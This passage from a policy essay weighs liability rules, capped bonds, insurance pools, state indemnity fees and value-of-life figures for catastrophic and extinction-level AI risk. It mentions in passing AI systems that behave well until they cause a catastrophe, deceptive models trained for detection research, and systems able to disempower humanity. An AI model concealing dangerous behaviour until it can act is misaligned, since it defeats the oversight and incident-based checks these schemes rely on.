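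Weil agrees that courts are unlikely to make the change. He replies that a legislature could, and that a statute would warn developers in advance, which might answer much of the due process concern. But he admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. Strict liability, a smaller part of his programme, has made more progress. Under it, developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill for it.

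Most US states let relatives sue for what they lost when someone dies, but not for what the life was worth to the person who died. Weil points out that, taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because nobody would be left to suffer a loss. He doubts that a court would go that far, but without a new statute juries might still undervalue deaths.

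Trout also expects courts' estimates to vary widely, and suspects that developers would rather invest in lawyers than in safety. He prefers that developers pay the government a fee for each training run. Weil answers that juries needn't be accurate as long as their errors cancel out on average, and that any policy for reducing the risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of its size. But the errors cancel out only if developers can pay the full awards. If half the juries awarded nothing and the other half awarded $164 billion, the average award would be the correct $82 billion, but a developer with $50 billion would pay only $25 billion on average.

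A developer might also remove the small incidents and leave the large risk in place. Replying to readers of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen and said the elasticity term was therefore very important. The term helps when some incidents reflect the catastrophic risk better than others. A developer that eliminates nine of ten kinds of incident still owes all of N through the tenth, so removing the uninformative ones doesn't reduce its punitive damages. But if it eliminates all ten, it owes nothing, however dangerous the system remains. And because the formula divides by the average elasticity, it doesn't account for every incident being a poor guide to the catastrophe, since the ratios would still be 1 if each elasticity were 0.01.

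Developers could achieve the same result by hiding incidents or by not looking for them. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that outsiders can't easily discover. Weil's rule makes this worse in one respect, because evidence of a larger risk raises N directly. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same danger in laboratories, and suggest leaving recent accidents out of the calculation or forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a laboratory reports one. A scheme that charges for near misses can't follow that advice, because it has to count them to set the charge.

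An expected-harm charge can also stop work that would benefit society. A sponsor that earned only $50 million from the $100 billion medical project would refuse to pay $82 million for its risk. Ramakrishnan would charge only careless developers, partly because negligence rules take better account of benefits to others. Weil would keep the full charge for the risk and pay for those benefits separately through grants, tax credits and prizes. Weil's approach is better if governments can identify the benefits, because a developer excused from the charge would have less reason to make its system safer.

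Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law cannot adequately address very large harms. Weil replied in print that this is true of compensation but not of punitive damages, which a court can collect while the developer is still solvent. Ramakrishnan's later article illustrates the difficulty with a developer that has less than $1 trillion and can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1 percent chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer goes bankrupt in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under a negligence rule, it has some reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might then find that it had been careful and therefore owed nothing.

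Weil's rule would restore the difference. The expected harms are $10 billion and $50 billion, so after a near miss the developer would owe $40 billion more for the more dangerous release. That works for a developer with $100 billion, but one with $5 billion would go bankrupt after either award, so it would again choose the more profitable release. It would also make that choice if it expected no near misses. In both cases, Weil would require developers to carry insurance that grows with the capabilities of their systems, so that a more cautious company also has to approve the release. An insurer can provide this check only for losses it can pay.

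## The case for a capped bond backed by industry pools and the state

Supporters of a capped bond would set it no higher than the amount a developer could actually lose. Insurers, rival companies and taxpayers would cover losses above the cap.

### Why a larger stake stops working

The main argument for a cap is Shavell's finding about judgment-proof parties. Suppose an AI developer is worth $50 billion, and its next release has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. More testing would lower the chance to 0.5 percent. The developer would pay at most the reduction in probability times its liability or its wealth, whichever is smaller, for that testing.

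| Liability for the disaster | Most the developer can lose | Most it would pay for the testing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $50 million |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $250 million |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $250 million |
| $82 quadrillion | $50 billion | $250 million |

If the disaster would kill a million people, the testing is worth $50 billion to society. Raising the liability from $10 billion to $50 billion makes the developer willing to pay five times as much for the testing, but raising it further has no effect.

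A deposit has the same limit. The developer can't post more than $50 billion, so a larger requirement would only stop the release.

### The nuclear model

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 encouraged private investment in nuclear power by limiting what each plant owner would owe the public after an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. If that might still fall short, they owe up to 5 percent more. Including this surcharge, the total available is about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress has committed only to decide whether more relief is needed.

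Owners pay the $15 billion only after an accident, so they don't have to set it aside in advance. The insurance is also cheap, averaging about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, or 0.2 percent of its cover. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available from the first layer.

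The shared layer is better at compensating victims than at deterring accidents, because the owner of a single reactor would contribute at most about $166 million whether the accident happened at its own plant or someone else's. A careless owner would also lose its plant, but that would happen even without the pool.

Sharing losses gives owners a reason to watch one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how this works at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, meaning its customers own it. Its members must join an industry institute that inspects their plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute went to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The mutual mainly insures members against damage to their own plants, so this is evidence for pooling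 in general more than for the liability pool.

The full $16.3 billion equals the value of about 1,630 deaths at $10 million each, or about a five-millionth of the reference sum.

### Rocket launches and the probable worst case

The US federal regulation *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* (eCFR) requires a rocket launch company to insure against the "maximum probable loss". For harm to the general public, this is the largest loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening, while the threshold for harm to government property and staff is one in 100,000.

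Suppose a launch has a one-in-a-million chance of doing at least $80 million of damage to the public, a one-in-ten-million chance of doing at least $200 million, and a one-in-a-billion chance of doing at least $3 billion. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, uses a cut-off of one in ten million for damage to the public, so the maximum probable loss is $200 million. The $3 billion accident doesn't affect it, and the FAA's *Financial Responsibility* warns that the maximum probable loss is not the maximum possible loss. A committee report published by the FAA recommends moving the cut-off to one in a million, which would reduce the insurance in this example to $80 million, and keeping the value of each casualty at $3 million.

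The regulations cap the required insurance for harm to the public at $500 million, or at the most the world market offers at a reasonable cost if that is less. They also provide for the federal government to pay claims above the insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion adjusted for inflation since 1989.

A regulator can ignore the worst case only if its probability falls below the cut-off. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 percent. That estimate covers AI as a whole, but it is 500,000 times the launch cut-off. If a single AI release had even a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, its maximum probable loss would be $82 quadrillion. Only the $500 million ceiling would keep the requirement affordable, so the ceiling would set the bond regardless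 of the risk calculation.

### Insurance for AI developers

Trout's 2024 proposal borrows most of its features from nuclear power. It covers events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have caused them. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, so victims could not sue other companies in the supply chain. Insurers could then offer the developer more coverage because they would not have to cover several companies for the same accident. A cap on liability would keep premiums affordable.

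Insurance would be compulsory, partly because the developers who most underestimate a risk are the most likely to rush ahead. A premium makes them pay now for the risk of a disaster they don't expect. But because the insurer pays the claim, insurance deters carelessness only if premiums or conditions of cover depend on what the developer does.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) narrows the proposal. Trout, who now works for an AI insurer, argues that requiring many AI businesses to carry about $100 million of general cover would achieve little, because the largest companies would insure themselves through captives (subsidiaries that cover only their parent company) and no independent party would check the risk. He would require only the few frontier developers to carry cover. Each would need at least about $2 billion for specified catastrophes, such as biological attacks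 and critical infrastructure failures, from a highly rated insurer that is not its own captive.

Insurers do not currently sell such cover. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of it at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, about 30 to 45 times the nuclear rate. He expects no offers far above $500 million. He proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint pool if the developers don't. A mutual would return surplus premiums to its members and could borrow their engineers to assess risks.

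The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one, because insurers have struggled to judge companies' risk from cyberattacks. Trout replies that insurers could still refuse to cover companies without certain safeguards. Even crude premiums based on the size of a business would discourage companies from releasing systems too widely or too fast, though they would give a company little reason to make a particular system safer.

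In Trout's case studies, insurers priced nuclear accidents fairly well because they knew the danger existed, even when they had few losses to learn from. But they were unprepared for terrorism in 2001 and business closures during COVID-19. Some AI catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, are familiar enough to model, while others may be as unexpected as those losses.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in layers of insurance. Conventional insurers would pay the first losses, and further layers would come from a mutual owned by frontier developers, from investors in catastrophe bonds and from the government. The report's contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and several insurers, but it does not represent their employers' views. The report forecasts that ordinary cover for businesses using AI agents will reach billions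 of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate, and it presents the catastrophe layers as preliminary.

Catastrophe bonds are the layer most like a deposit. Investors put money in a trust and receive high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster occurs. This guarantees funds for victims but does less to deter the developer, because the investors bear the loss. These bonds are also expensive and make up only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market.

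### Making rivals pay

Friedman would make rival AI companies pay whatever the developer responsible for the harm can't. The proposal is modeled on US state guaranty funds, through which surviving insurers cover a failed insurer's unpaid claims. Riskier companies would owe more, with risk estimated from measures such as computing power and AI revenue.

Suppose five equally risky developers are worth $50 billion each, and one causes $150 billion of damage. It pays $50 billion and fails, and the other four pay $25 billion each. The combined $150 billion would cover a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman puts at $125 billion, but not another pandemic like COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The fund might also shrink when victims needed it, because a disaster at one AI company would probably reduce the value of the others.

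Friedman argues that having others pay for a company's mistakes would not encourage recklessness, because the company would normally have to exhaust its own money first and so would have as much to lose as before. The public already bears the losses that a bankrupt company can't pay. Moving those losses to rivals gives companies that understand the technology a reason to share safety tools and put pressure on careless competitors.

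This partly gets around Shavell's limit, because a liability above the developer's own wealth can still increase what its rivals would pay to prevent the accident. In the example, they have $100 billion at stake. It is less clear that they could influence the developer. A nuclear mutual can inspect its members' plants, but AI companies compete directly and guard their methods from one another. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that the companies could agree on safety practices and outside audits.

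### What the state would charge

Governments can't credibly promise to leave victims without help after a disaster, so they already insure developers, usually without charging them. Trout and his colleagues propose that the government offer this protection openly and require premiums, security measures and disclosure in return. The US program that shares terrorism losses with insurers is a simple subsidy by comparison, and Trout and his colleagues cite evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking.

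The nuclear scheme once charged plants an indemnity fee based on their maximum power output. Better maintenance didn't lower the fee, so operators could reduce it only by choosing a smaller reactor. Trout's plan for state indemnity would instead charge a fee for each AI training run above a computing threshold, based on how likely experts thought a disaster was.

Developers know most about their systems but have an interest in understating the danger. Trout would therefore pay the surveyed experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and earns more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If 30 percent of experts choose "1 in 1,000" when the group expected only 10 percent to do so, those experts earn a bonus. Honest answers maximise the expected payment if each expert believes that enough of the others are honest.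 The government could leave out a developer's estimate when calculating that developer's fee, and collusion would bring heavy fines.

The fees could pay for safety research. Under the funding formula that Trout recommends, the government adds more to a project when several developers support it. A project with $4 million from one developer would receive nothing extra, while one with $1 million from each of four developers would receive another $12 million from the government. This favours research that many companies need but none wants to fund alone.

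Trout concedes that governments are also judgment-proof when the harm is existential. The indemnity can't compensate anyone for such harm, so the payment becomes a fee for expected harm. The state's layer can therefore price the risk of extinction only if the experts' probability estimates are good enough to use.

### What the offender stands to gain

The gain rule, which ties the stake to the profit from cheating, is another way to set a cap. Extinction Bounties' repeated $1 million fines for forbidden AI work are an example.

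A person's wealth still limits how much a fine can deter them. Suppose forbidden work pays a programmer an extra $200,000, with a one-in-two chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so the work doesn't pay. If the programmer has only $300,000 and the authorities can't take future earnings, the expected loss falls to $150,000, and the work pays again.

Ruan and Zhang allow for the possibility that an offender loses only part of its stake. Their condition for deterring a single AI agent is:

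chance of detection × stake × share forfeited > profit from cheating

If an agent could steal $100,000, faces a 50 percent chance of detection and would lose 80 percent of its stake if caught, the stake must exceed $250,000 to deter the theft. With the same chance of detection, a $2 billion bond that a developer would lose in full deters violations worth less than $1 billion to it. That might be enough to keep the developer from skipping an audit, but it would be too little if skipping the audit let the company reach the market first with a dominant product.

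Gatta and colleagues also examined whether the cost of locking up a stake could make the stake counterproductive. An agent that steals loses its stake once, but an honest agent pays every period to keep its stake locked up. If locking up a dollar costs 5 cents per period and the agent discounts future income by 3 percent per period, the lifetime cost is worth $1.67 today, which is more than the dollar a thief would forfeit.

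In the simplest version of their model, where honest work leaves an agent's reputation unchanged, a larger stake can make theft more tempting to an agent with a lot of business, but it never makes theft the more profitable choice where honesty was before. That result assumes that honest agents earn more in fees than they spend on keeping the stake. If keeping the stake cost more than the fees, raising it could increase theft, a possibility that Gatta and colleagues leave for future work.

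The nuclear pool avoids most of this cost because owners pay only after an accident, but victims then depend on those owners still having the money. A deposit is certain to be there but expensive to hold, which is a reason to keep it well below the owner's total wealth and cover the next layer with promises to pay.

### The harm above the cap

A capped bond does not charge a developer for harm above the cap. Suppose a developer with a $2 billion bond cuts its chance of causing extinction from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Its expected loss falls by $18 million, while the reduction in risk is worth $738 trillion at the reference sum. If the developer instead limits the worst case to a million deaths, it saves nothing, because it would still forfeit the whole bond in that disaster.

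Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability. A legal limit well above what a developer owns, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at risk than unlimited liability that nobody could collect. This argument is convincing if the developer will operate anyway, but it doesn't address the view that a developer unable to pay for the worst case should not operate at all. Trout rejects that view because he regards stopping AI development for lack of insurance as a policy failure.

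Trout also argues that a cap far above $200 billion would probably reduce activity without increasing care. He presents this as a judgment and gives no measurements to support the figure. Less activity may be desirable, since his 2025 article suggests that competition could be pushing developers to release systems faster and more widely than is good for society.

A third defence is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. One proposal would require the most ambitious AI laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, though its author guesses that this would provide only about a tenth of the ideal incentive. The author hopes the requirement would restrain an overconfident laboratory that dismisses the danger of extinction. The insurer might still see a 5 percent chance that the laboratory's system would start a minor war, and demand safeguards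 that also made extinction less likely.

A capped bond can do a lot in that case, because the insurer doesn't need to believe in the larger danger. It does much less if the most dangerous systems behave well until they cause a catastrophe, or if preventing extinction requires different, more expensive safeguards. Weil's punitive damages have the same weakness, because they also rely on smaller accidents. Trout says liability and insurance cannot fully replace regulation. For dangers that smaller accidents don't reveal, his scheme depends on the state's fee and on direct rules about what developers may build.

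## The case for setting no price at all

Full-value and expected-harm bonds both start from a dollar figure for everyone's life, and a capped bond leaves out most of that figure. Some critics think it is a mistake to set the figure at all. They would let courts and legislatures decide which risks to allow without pricing the lives at stake, because money is no use to a person who has died.

### Why money cannot settle a death

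The philosopher John Broome made the classic version of this argument in *Trying to value a life* (1978). He was arguing against the "compensation test", a common justification for adding up costs and benefits in dollars. In his description of the test, everyone who would gain from a project names the most they would pay for it, and everyone who would lose names the least they would accept. If the first total is larger than the second and the winners actually pay the losers, nobody ends up worse off, so the project is good.

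Now suppose the project is certain to kill one known person immediately, with no chance to leave money to anyone. No sum would compensate her, so her loss counts as infinite and the project fails, however much good it does. The economist E. J. Mishan avoided this problem by valuing the risk before anyone knows who will die, which is also how the value of a statistical life is calculated. If a project will kill one of 10,000 people, each might accept $1,000 for the risk, and a large benefit can then outweigh the death.

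Broome thinks that pricing the risk of death rather than the death itself exploits people's ignorance. Suppose a computer has put the victim's name in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, everyone takes the $1,000 and the project goes ahead. If someone opens it first, the person named refuses every offer and the project fails. The same person would die in either case, so Broome sees no reason why not knowing the name should make the death cheaper. He adds that a project killing a thousand unknown people would look better than one killing a single known person. And if people ignore a risk of one in ten million, a country of fifty million could kill five people at random and record no cost.

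The economists Gould and Thaler found a similar conflict in health care. Society's preferences change once it knows who will fall ill, even if it knew the number of patients in advance.

Broome accepts that some projects are worthwhile even though they cause deaths, and he does not conclude from a failed compensation test that killing someone is always wrong. A failed test means only that money cannot leave everybody unharmed. He compares money to roses. No number of roses would make up for a major loss, but this reflects the limits of roses and doesn't make the loss infinitely bad.

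Putting an infinite price on extinction is different from putting no price on it, and much less practical. The law professor Eric Johnson ran into the problem when he studied lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) shows that if the loss is infinite, the expected cost is zero when the probability is zero, but infinite when the probability is one in a trillion. Physicists had said there was no significant risk, which is consistent with both probabilities. A regulator who used an infinite price would have to forbid anything with the slightest chance of ending the world.

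### From one victim to everyone

The government in Broome's example knows that somebody will die, but not who. Extinction would kill everyone, so there is no doubt about who the victims would be, but when the chance of it is one in a million, probably nobody will die.

Johnson has an argument that would close this gap. A peach either carries a lethal strain of bacteria or it doesn't, and odds of one in a billion describe only the eater's ignorance. Likewise, the laws of physics either allow a collider to make a dangerous black hole or they don't. If they do, anyone who accepted $10 for the risk has unknowingly sold their life.

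That argument proves less than it seems to. The correct compensation is zero if the collider is safe and infinite if it isn't, and a government that doesn't know which is true can't choose between them. The government in Broome's example could do better than ask people what they would accept, because it knew there would be a death. A government facing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction doesn't know whether extinction will happen, so it is reasonable to weight that outcome by its probability.

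Broome would probably agree. In *How to value a person's life* (2022), he holds that a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is exactly one ten-thousandth as bad as death. He proposes valuing lives in money by asking what people would pay for extra time in various conditions, then adjusting for how much money matters to each of them. He objects to adding up payments without that adjustment. He also sets aside any value the human species has beyond the wellbeing of its members, and warns that his method may therefore miss some of the badness of extinction. His work gives good reason to distrust the reference sum of $82 quadrillion, but not to give up on every figure.

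### Consent to a risk of death

The argument from consent doesn't depend on anyone dying for certain. It begins with the fact that the payment people require grows faster than the risk, because the likelier they are to die, the less likely they are to spend the money. In the simplest case, money is worthless to the dead and every extra dollar is equally useful to the living. Someone who accepts very small risks at a rate of V dollars per life would then need

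C = V × p ÷ (1 − p)

to accept a risk p. With V at $10 million, C is $10 for a one-in-a-million risk and about $101,000 for 1 percent. It reaches $10 million for one in two and $990 million for 99 percent, and no finite sum is enough for certain death.

Extra dollars matter less to the rich, so the real curve is steeper. If no fortune could make a person's life twice as good, no payment would persuade them to accept a one-in-two risk of death, because a half chance of the richer life would be worth less than the life they already have. Johnson reports that the judge Richard Posner likewise thought people might demand an infinite sum at those odds.

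Some people would refuse even at much smaller risks, out of principle or on behalf of their children. If one person in a million would turn down any offer, 8,200 of the 8.2 billion people covered by a deal would refuse it. In the compensation test, one person's infinite price makes the total infinite. Under Nate Soares's scheme, in which developers pay everyone they endanger, they could therefore pay nearly everyone and still lack the agreement of the people who object most.

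A rule of unanimous consent would also let people veto a project just to get a better price. Someone who would be content with $10 could hold out for $10 billion, knowing the project needs their signature. If every risk required everyone's agreement, no aircraft could fly over a city. Societies allow many small risks under common rules, and most people who bear those risks also benefit from the activities that create them.

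Extinction risk differs from those risks in size and permanence, but it isn't spread less fairly. Broome thinks fairness, which he treats as separate from the amount of harm, favors sharing a danger among many people instead of a few, and an extinction risk is shared as widely as possible. The benefits may be shared less widely. A developer that keeps most of the profit while everyone bears the risk has a weak claim to have bought anyone's consent. The usual remedy is a public decision about whether the work may go ahead, because a legislature, unlike a buyer, can bind people who disagree.

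### Precaution and injunctions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed one principle for irreversible harm and another for catastrophic harm. When harm is irreversible, a government should be willing to pay extra to keep its options open until it learns more, as an investor pays for the right to decide later. When harm is catastrophic, it should give full weight to unlikely disasters and pay for a margin of safety. If nobody can assign probabilities, it may sometimes choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein rejects the stronger rule of forbidding anything that might be dangerous, because a ban can also cause harm, for example if banning an AI system delays a cure and people die of the disease. His principles don't require an exact price for extinction, but someone still has to decide how much extra to pay.

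Courts can stop an activity with an injunction, an order backed by the threat of punishment. They grant one when money paid afterwards would be an inadequate remedy, so the difficulty of pricing a death helps the plaintiff. Johnson's best example is a 1940s dispute in the mountains of Kentucky. A railway asked a court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the ground might slide onto the track. The trial judge refused, reasoning that money could pay for damaged track and that a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeal court reversed, holding that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

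Taken literally, that would stop nearly everything. In an 1892 case, a New York court refused to ban blasting bedrock, partly because a ban would have ended public building in the city. Courts seldom forbid conduct only because it is careless, since they can't tell whether it will ever injure anyone. By 2009, no court had ruled on whether the collider was dangerous.

One test for a temporary injunction asks whether the plaintiff has raised serious questions and whether the hardship of going without the order clearly outweighs the hardship of granting it. When the alleged harm is the end of the world, the second part is easy to meet, so the decision depends on the first. A judge can't check the physics, so Johnson suggests examining the people who did. The judge would ask whether their theory might be defective, whether they had been careful or credulous, and what they stood to gain. Investigators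 of the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* similarly blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that struck the wing. A judge could apply the same test to an AI company without needing a dollar figure. Johnson's attempts to calculate one ranged from zero to several septillion dollars.

### Two attempts to stop AI development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' statements that their technology might someday destroy humanity.

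A bill sponsored by Sanders and Casar, which has not become law, would do something similar by statute. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on other advanced systems would pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Developers would then need the agency's approval before deploying such systems, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

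### When liability makes the danger worse

Penalties sized by the harm may also fall on people who are trying to prevent it. *Litigating Catastrophe* (Leach, 2022) gives the example of wildfires. The US Forest Service sets small, controlled fires to burn off dead wood that would otherwise feed a large one. The law generally protects the agency when it fights a fire that is already burning, but some courts have let victims sue when a controlled fire escapes. Officials therefore have a reason to wait for the large fire. Government lawyers may have strengthened that reason by winning large sums from companies that started fires, including $102 million from a railway, because victims of escaped controlled fires could seek damages on the same scale.

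The evidence is indirect. Studies of private landowners found that greater liability led to fewer controlled fires but also fewer escaped fires, so some of the deterrence was useful. Leach knows of no study of the Forest Service itself and infers that its officials respond to liability at least as strongly.

Leach asks three questions about any lawsuit over a catastrophic risk: whether regulation already deals with the risk, whether the defendant creates the risk or reduces it, and whether the suit addresses the underlying cause. The suit against the AI developers looks promising by those standards, because Congress hasn't regulated the technology, the defendants are building it, and the suit is aimed at development itself. But the companies also do safety research, which may require training a deceptive model to learn how to detect one. A bond sized by the worst case would discourage that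 work too. Leach's article is a good argument for exempting or subsidising defensive work, which a government could do under any of the bond schemes.

### The price implied by a decision

Economists' standard reply to people who refuse to name a figure is that their choices imply one anyway. According to the textbook chapter *Valuing Life*, anyone who would pay only a limited amount to remove a small risk of death has implicitly put a finite value on their own life.

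The same reasoning applies to a regulator that weighs outcomes by their probability. If it approves a project worth B dollars that has a probability p of causing extinction, it values the harm of extinction at no more than B ÷ p. If it rejects the project, it values that harm at B ÷ p or more. For a $1 billion project, approval at a one-in-a-billion risk implies a value of at most $1 quintillion, and rejection at a one-in-a-million risk implies at least $1 quadrillion. The reference sum lies between these two values.

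In *The social disvalue of premature deaths* (2014), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers two ways to resist putting a price on life. One is to rank life above all other goods, so that saving more lives is always better whatever it costs. She finds that this leads to absurd results in public policy, since a health service has to stop spending at some point. The other is to say that lives and money can't be compared. Greaves calls this a "mere refusal to face up to the issue", because the government still has to choose.

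She is right about budgets, but a choice doesn't always need dollars. The medical research that would save 10,000 lives carries a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. That is an expected loss of about eight lives, so a regulator can compare the expected deaths with the lives saved. Implied prices can also be inconsistent, as when a legislature bans one danger and tolerates a worse one, and stating a figure would at least expose the inconsistency. A regulator who licenses risky work without giving a figure makes the same tradeoff as one who publishes a figure, but gives the public less to challenge.

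### How far the reply reaches a ban

A ban implies only a minimum price for the harm, and sometimes a very modest one. Suppose an AI system would be worth $10 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. Banning it makes sense if extinction is worse than losing $1 quadrillion, or about $122,000 for each person alive. A legislator who is sure of that can support the ban without deciding whether the right figure is $10 million per life. If the chance were one in a billion, the same ban would imply a value of at least $1.2 trillion per person. Refusing to set a price therefore gets harder to defend as the risk shrinks.

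A ban also leaves open the question of price for systems it doesn't cover. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, officials would have to decide which systems just short of superintelligence are safe enough to approve. Whenever they approved one with some remaining risk, they would put an upper limit on the price of the harm.

A ban needs penalties too, but setting them by the gain rule doesn't require a price for the harm. If a forbidden system would be very profitable, though, few companies could pay a large enough fine. The bill instead provides for the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company, and for up to 20 years in prison. Dissolution has the same limit as a fine, because the owners can lose no more than their stake in the company. Prison can deter an executive whose possible gain exceeds anything a court could collect, but only if inspectors find the system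 before it causes a catastrophe.

A bond could help with companies that operate just below the legal limit. They would forfeit it if inspectors found a forbidden training run, even if the system had hurt no one. The size of the bond would depend on the profit from crossing the limit and the quality of the inspections, not on the value anyone puts on human survival.

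## What the lives of a whole population are worth in dollars

The reference sum of $82 quadrillion assigns the same dollar value to every life in the world, but that value comes mostly from studies of American workers and the small risks of their jobs. Using it for extinction means applying that value to people who earn much less than Americans, and to a risk much larger than that of any ordinary job.

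### How economists measure the price of a risk

Workers usually want more pay for a dangerous job. Economists compare wages across jobs with different death rates, adjust for other differences between the jobs, and treat the remaining extra pay as the price of the extra risk. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) puts the average American worker's risk of dying on the job at about 1 in 25,000 a year, and the extra pay for it at about $360. Dividing $360 by the risk gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9 million. Employers occasionally make the premium explicit, as when the Philadelphia Zoo paid elephant handlers an extra $1,000 a year because elephants are the most dangerous animals for zookeepers.

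Shoppers' choices provide a check on the wage studies. Used cars with better safety records sell for more, and the extra price of cars with air bags implies a VSL close to the one US agencies use. In the United Kingdom, where wage studies give unstable results, the government relies on surveys of what people would pay for a smaller risk.

The VSL varies widely around these averages. It is far below $9 million for workers in dangerous jobs and may be $20 million or more for those in safer ones. This would be expected if the people who mind danger least take the dangerous jobs. Nobody can avoid the risk of extinction by changing jobs, so a price for that risk must also cover the people who mind danger most.

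### What US agencies use now

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes. At the current value, the lives of everyone living today are worth $116 quadrillion.

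In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, or about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in a Federal Register notice (2026) and returned to one figure for all ages. The commissioners objected that the value of a life would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday, and that the evidence came from only four surveys, none of them about product safety. If three in ten people alive are children, doubling the value of their lives would raise the world total by 30 percent.

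The EPA made a bigger change in January 2026, when it stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* reports that the agency is waiting until it is "confident enough in the modeling" of those benefits. The EPA's analysis of a rule for gas turbines therefore gave the cost to industry, about $22.6 million a year, but no dollar figure for health. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises the agency for attacking peer-reviewed methods that it had used for decades. A regulator that demanded the same confidence before pricing the harm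 from AI could not base the size of a bond on that harm.

### Why courts award less

Ford's Pinto could catch fire if another car hit it from behind. When Ford considered moving the fuel tank, it valued each death at $200,000, the average court award for a wrongful death at the time. It estimated that the change would cost $137.5 million, more than the value it put on the deaths and injuries, and left the tank where it was.

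Wrongful-death awards are much lower than the VSL because they largely replace relatives' lost income and leave out what life was worth to the person who died. The difference can decide whether a safety rule passes. In 1982, the US workplace safety agency valued lives by lost earnings and medical bills, and its proposed rule on warning workers about hazards failed a cost-benefit test. Viscusi redid the analysis with a VSL of $3 million, roughly ten times as much per life, and the government approved the rule.

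A court award may be enough to support a family, but a bond also has to deter harm, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is the better starting point. Viscusi also recommends basing fines on the VSL, divided by the chance of detection, as under the harm rule. General Motors failed to report a faulty ignition switch that the company now links to 124 deaths. At $9.2 million per life, the lives lost were worth about $1.14 billion, but the regulator could fine the company at most $35 million.

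A higher published value per life can also lead juries to award larger punitive damages. Viscusi presented hypothetical cases to nearly 700 people eligible for jury service and found that they tended to set punitive damages above whatever value per life the company had used. If jurors treated the figure behind a bond in the same way, developers would have a reason to argue for a low one.

### People outside the United States

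People with more money pay more for safety. Economists adjust the VSL for income with the formula

VSL abroad = US VSL × (income abroad ÷ US income)^ε

where ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. Viscusi reports estimates from 0.5 to more than 1 among American workers. For a country with one-thirtieth of US income, a US VSL of $10 million becomes about $333,000 at an elasticity of 1 and $61,000 at 1.5. The higher elasticity is plausible for comparisons between rich and poor countries, because people who spend most of their income on food have little left for safety.

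World output per person was about $14,400 in 2025, while Gilson (2026) gives about $86,000 for the United States. If the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) is 1, the average VSL is about $1.7 million and the world total is $13.7 quadrillion, a sixth of the reference sum. The distribution of income among countries doesn't affect that total, because VSL is then proportional to income.

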